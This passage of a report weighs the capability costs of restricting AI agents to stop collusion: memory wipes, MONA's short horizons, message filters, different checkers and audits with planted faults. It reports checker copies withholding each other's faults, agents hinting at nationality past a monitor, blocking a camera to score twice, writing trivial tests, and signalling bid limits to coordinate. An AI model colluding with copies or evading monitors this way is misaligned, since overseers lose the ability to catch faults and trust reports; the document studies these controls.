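But the developer also gives every instance the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and so the same defaults and much the same reasoning. Carissimo and colleagues studied settings such as the exploration rate, not weights, so their results do not measure the effect of shared weights. In their simulations, joint profits were highest when a fast, patient learner that explored a lot was paired with a slow, short-sighted one that explored little, which is a reason not to rely on varying the settings alone.

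### What is left of each method

Methods aimed at retaliation have little use if instances do not retaliate. For example, a penalty for responding to a report never applies to two copies that stay silent by default. Changing partners is equally ineffective if the new partner is another copy.

Rewards and penalties are also hard to apply to AI instances. An instance that ends with its task has no later rounds where it could lose anything, and, as the supervisor model showed, no reward is large enough to motivate a checker that doesn't value rewards.

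Testing for regret carries over better, because the result doesn't depend on why an agent acts as it does. An instance that keeps silent in the code-review game fails the test even if it does so because it expects its copy to stay silent too. A market regulator has to estimate what a seller would have earned at other prices, but a developer can plant a known fault, run the same model on it many times and score each verdict directly. This works only for faults the principal already knows how to recognise, and an instance may treat planted faults differently from real ones.

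| Method | Assumption it needs | Does it hold for instances? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting or wiping memory | Coordination depends on a record, and agents have no other copy of it | Only partly. Copies share defaults from training and may find records elsewhere | Whether a developer can find every place where instances leave notes |
| Making choices random | Agents coordinate because their choices happen to match while they learn | Mostly not. Randomness weakens shared defaults but not the belief that a copy will choose alike | How to make the reasoning of copies diverge, and by how much |
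| Adding noise to what agents see | Agents respond to each other's actions | Not for shared goals or defaults, but yes where checkers follow a visible majority | Whether hiding verdicts until all have decided is enough |
| Changing partners | A new partner behaves differently from the old one | Not if the new partner is another copy | How different two models have to be |
| Lowering the discount factor or penalising retaliation | Threats of future punishment sustain coordination | Often not, since copies can coordinate in a single round | Whether training can remove the habit of cooperating with copies |
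| Training or testing for low regret | Somebody can score each action, taking the others' actions as given | Yes, for faults that the principal already knows about | Whether results on planted faults predict behaviour on real ones |
| Rewarding reports | The checker values its own reward more than the worker's success | Uncertain, especially if copies share a goal | How to measure what an instance values |
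| Using different models with separate tasks | The systems do not share goals, defaults or ways of reasoning | Partly. Mixing models lowers agreement without ending it | Whether variety still helps as models become more capable |

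## What the restrictions cost in capability

Two instances that review each other's code work better if they remember which faults they have already fixed, tell each other what they changed, and take into account whether the program will still run next week. Collusion against their principal can depend on the same abilities. Idowu and colleagues suggest that after detecting collusion, a platform could disable agents' communication channels, cut off their shared memory or shorten their planning horizons. However, honest agents also use communication, shared memory and long-term planning. Similarly, public information in human markets helps expose corruption but also lets firms monitor each other's prices.

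A restriction reduces agents' capability if it makes them complete less of the work that the principal wanted, or need more time and computation to do it. In that case, nobody gains what the owner loses. An owner can also earn less without any loss of capability. In the two-price game, a seller whose program stops coordinating earns 0.3 per round instead of 0.7, but its customers pay less.

### Memory

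In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three language models on text simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The agents worked through training tasks, saved something from them in memory, and then attempted new tasks with that memory frozen. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each model completed, averaged over the three kinds of task.

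| Kept from earlier tasks | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 45 | 53 |
| Rules and summaries | 33 | 52 | 62 |
| Raw records and rules | 25 | 55 | 68 |
| Raw records | 36 | 60 | 65 |
| Raw records, plus guidance written for each task and then deleted | 44 | 68 | 68 |

Across all three models, agents with no memory completed 41 per cent of tasks, compared with 54 per cent for agents with raw records. Wiping memory between tasks would therefore reduce the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. Stored rules helped less than raw records and sometimes lowered performance. One method that distils rules from experience reduced Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household chores from 29 to 7 per cent.

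Deleting the guidance after each task gave the best result in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, but these agents still kept every raw record. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can infer a deleted rule again from records of what it did while following the rule. A habit of not reporting faults could return in the same way. The kind of forgetting that least reduces capability may therefore do little to prevent coordination. Cahyono's code checkers usually kept their habit when they lost only one kind of record.

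Agents also need records within a single long task. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), a GPT-4.1 agent had to find a set number of documents in each of 36 tasks. It succeeded in 44.4 per cent of them when it had a filter for duplicates and a record of the pages it had already searched, and in 72.2 per cent when it could also store promising documents and submit them later.

Memory matters less when a task needs little information from the past. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), agents doing simulated household chores succeeded 90 per cent of the time without stored examples or plans from earlier successes. Adding a stored plan of the stages raised this only to 92 per cent, but it cut the average number of steps from about 21 to 16.

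Deleting old material from an agent's prompt can even improve its performance. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) describes a feature that removes outdated search results and file contents. In Anthropic's internal test of web research, this alone improved performance by 29 per cent, and letting the agent also save notes raised the gain to 39 per cent. A designer can apparently delete a lot if the agent keeps what it still needs.

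The effect of replacing the full history with something smaller is less clear. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of tasks that depend on each other, such as buying a television and later a stand that fits it. A small GPT-5 model with its whole history in the prompt completed 16 per cent of the chains. With separate memory systems that condense the history, it completed 12 to 14 per cent and took between a third and four fifths longer per task. With systems that search the history for relevant passages, it completed 17 to 20 per cent, but was also slower than with the full history. In web searches, where the histories were longest, it completed 6 per cent with the full history and 28 per cent with the best search system. The main results include no agent without memory, so they don't measure how much capability an agent would lose in a complete wipe.

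Restricting memory may reduce capability more as models improve. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that saved notes improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent for the game's sequel that never sees its own chat log, because the program assembles each prompt from five separate layers of memory. A designer could use such a system to remove only what agents record about each other. The other tests in this section can't show how much capability this would remove, because they measure how well agents do a task and not how they deal with a partner.

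### Short horizons

Lowering a pricing program's discount factor makes threats of future punishment ineffective, but it also makes the program neglect other future benefits. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep some foresight. They designed their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn rewards the designer never intended.

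Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so it trains the agent to maximise

r₀ + δ · r₁ + δ² · r₂ + …

Under MONA, the agent maximises only

r₀ + A₀,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A₀ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If a plan pays off in a way that the overseer did not foresee, none of that reward goes back to the steps that prepared it.

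Whether this prevents coordination depends on what the overseer approves of. Suppose the overseer of a seller in the two-price game wants to maximize the seller's profit, uses a discount factor of 0.95 and expects any undercut to bring low prices forever. Pricing high then earns 0.7 in profit plus 13.3 in approval, and undercutting earns 1 plus 5.7, so the agent prices high although it looks only one round ahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures the value of continuing with the best strategy, MONA finds a best strategy, which can be collusive for a patient seller. An overseer working for the customers would have to withhold approval from high prices.

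Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward than agents given ordinary training in all three of the paper's main environments, but the designers did not want agents to get the extra reward. In one environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned more for correct tests and for passing them, but nothing for tests that covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. It scored higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, more thorough tests.

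In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. With MONA, it did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

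The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Using the original data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents used this trick in 91.5 per cent of games after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent after training with MONA.

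The original MONA experiment used exact approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, as a real overseer might have to. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This result is a poor estimate of how much MONA reduces capability, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps and the original experiment used about a million. The short training may also explain the lack of cheating, since an agent that has barely learned a task has little chance to cheat at it.

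The restrictions mainly reduce capability when a good plan would surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) proves that without such approval, any fixed planning horizon can make an agent's costs arbitrarily many times higher than necessary. Suppose an agent can answer a question by direct measurement at a cost of 1,100, or build an instrument for 10 and then measure for 1. If the instrument's benefit comes later than the agent can look ahead, the agent measures directly, at 100 times the necessary cost. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

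Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on coordination between two agents, but the result was inconclusive. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more highly in half of them. They could have taken turns winning for a penny. Agents that learned from one auction at a time bid up to their limits. Agents trained on the whole series discovered ways to coordinate and earned higher rewards when they did, but they too ended up bidding up to their limits. Because neither group sustained coordination, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it or how much capability would be lost in doing so.

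A shortcut for overseers also failed. The researchers let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval for the first step. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model, so the cheating returned. An overseer who judges an instance's work by letting a copy continue it could have the same problem.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time, because the risks were still limited. They recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

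### Messages

Filtering messages only for forbidden content can leave agents nearly as capable, but they may find ways around the filter. In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The average penalty soon fell below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the decisions still depended on nationality. Some of the bidding agents shared their limits through their opening bids, starting at 0.0001 if they had a high limit and at 0.01 if they had a low one. A designer could remove this signal by rounding the bids, but honest bidders would then lose precision too.

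Having another model paraphrase every message might remove hints in the wording, but it could also lose facts that the receiver needs. The loan task would be a good way to measure that loss. If cash flow is the only other useful clue, a paraphrase that removed every hint and kept every fact would lower accuracy from 100 to about 70 per cent. The designer wants that drop, but any further drop would be a loss of capability.

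A limit on length can be more damaging. Cahyono's 200-character limit forced code checkers that obeyed the rule about complete logs to reject even good work. As a result, the principal lost nearly all the useful verdicts, and the agents had a reason to break the rule.

Complete logs would have cost little to read. The longest had 24,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a log of that length costs about 6 cents.

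### Different checkers and audits

If a principal uses a different model as the checker instead of a copy of the worker, the checker may be weaker. Suppose a copy can find 90 per cent of the worker's faults but withholds a share s of those it finds, while a weaker model finds 60 per cent and reports them all. The copy exposes 0.9 · (1 − s) of the faults, so the weaker model is the better checker once s is above a third. If s is one half, the copy exposes 45 per cent, and the two checkers together would expose 78 per cent if their misses were independent. Models often miss the same faults, so the real figure would probably be lower. Using both also means the principal pays for two checks and loses any good work that the weaker model wrongly rejects.

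Limiting the checker's memory may do more harm than good. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests a second model that advises an agent during customer-service tasks. When the adviser had a maintained record of the conversation and the agent's open goals, it improved results in all three areas tested. Without the record, its advice still helped with telecoms but made the agent worse at airline requests.

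Anthropic's launch data for Fable 5 give some idea of how often a permanent check interrupts ordinary work. Separate AI systems screen the model's use for dangerous requests, and an older model answers the ones they flag. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic says some of the flagged requests are harmless. These systems look for misuse by people, so a check for coordination between instances could interrupt work more or less often.

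The computing cost of an audit depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is. If a checker hides 5 per cent of the faults it finds, an auditor who plants 59 faults that it can find has a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it hides 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,000. At 16 cents per check (6 for reading a long log and 10 for a 2,000-token answer), these tests would cost about $10 and $480. The auditor can run them in parallel before deployment, so they need not take long. The regret test takes far longer because it relies on real sales.

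### When a ban on information could prevent competition

Regulators could also restrict the information that pricing algorithms get from each other, but this might prevent competition instead of protecting it. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) make this argument against recent laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Senate. They prove that in some games, a learner with no swap regret inevitably produces valuable information about its opponent, even if it sees only its own payoffs. Information is valuable here if it lets a player earn more than any single fixed action would have.

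Their proof builds on a simple example. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds and conditions change halfway through, without warning.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in rounds 1–50 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Payoff in rounds 51–100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first half, the learner has to choose action 1, which earns it 25, because conditions might never change and it would then regret anything else. After the change, it can choose action 1 at most 25 more times, because beyond that it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It can't switch to action 3 either, because action 2 now earns more. It therefore chooses action 2 at least 25 times and finishes with at least 25. No fixed action would have earned more than 0, so the learner has gained from the information its own choices carry about the change.

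In the theorem, the change comes from adding a second player who is a smooth learner, meaning that it moves only gradually towards a slightly better action, as several standard algorithms do. After each round, both players see what each of their actions would have earned. For any such pair of algorithms and any sufficiently large number of rounds, there is a game in which their overall play stays a fixed distance away from every outcome that has neither swap regret nor valuable information. Every Nash equilibrium is such an outcome, so the players don't reach one.

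The theorem proves that such games exist but does not show that real markets resemble them. Hartline and colleagues concede that their worst case may be unrepresentative, and they cite proofs that common algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in certain auctions and forms of price competition. In the two-price game, a no-regret learner prices low in almost every round. It could have earned the same by always pricing low, so information about its rival does not increase its earnings.

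The result is a good argument against banning every kind of implicit information exchange, because enforcing such a ban would also mean forbidding some good learning algorithms. It is a much weaker argument against narrower rules. A seller barred from using its rivals' confidential data can still learn from its own sales, and the learners in the theorem use only their own payoffs. Hartline and colleagues themselves favour closer scrutiny of shared software vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

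### Who pays

If a blanket ban did keep prices from reaching the competitive level, customers would pay for it. Most of the other costs fall on the agent's owner, who will adopt a restriction voluntarily only if it brings the owner enough benefit. Let c be what the restriction costs the owner per task, H the harm it prevents per task, and σ the owner's share of that harm. The restriction is worthwhile overall if H > c, but the owner gains from it only if

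σ · H > c.

Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and wiping memory lowers the success rate from 54 to 41 per cent, as in the averages from Wang and colleagues, so c is 0.13. If the wipe also prevents a hidden fault in one task out of 50, and each fault does damage of 10, H is 0.2. The wipe is worthwhile overall because H exceeds c, but an owner who bears half the damage avoids a loss of only 0.1 while giving up 0.13, and so won't adopt it.

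Sellers have even less reason to adopt restrictions, because they profit from the coordination that harms their customers. They would lose those profits, and persistent exploration would further reduce their revenue, by between 1 and 6 per cent in Wu and Zeevi's simulations.

A company that runs AI instances has a better reason to restrict them because it usually suffers some of the damage when they let faulty work through. But part of the damage may fall on customers or strangers, and the company still competes with others whose agents remember everything. Monitoring can also burden customers. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help detect attacks, including traffic from businesses that might prefer to have it deleted immediately.

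To weigh c against H, researchers need to measure both on the same agents. Wang and colleagues measured task success but not coordination, while Cahyono's short code checks provide little evidence of how much a memory limit would reduce performance on long projects. In a better experiment, researchers would give pairs of instances long tasks with planted faults and vary how many past episodes the instances can remember, for example ten, five, two or none. At each setting, they would record the share of tasks completed and the share of faults that both instances noticed but did not report. Running single instances under the same limits would help separate the effect of lost memory from that of lost cooperation.

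The researchers could then repeat the experiment with shorter messages, shorter horizons or different checkers. If two restrictions reduce silence equally, the better one is whichever lets the agents complete more tasks. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment for new models, since a memory limit that barely reduces one model's capability may reduce its successor's much more.
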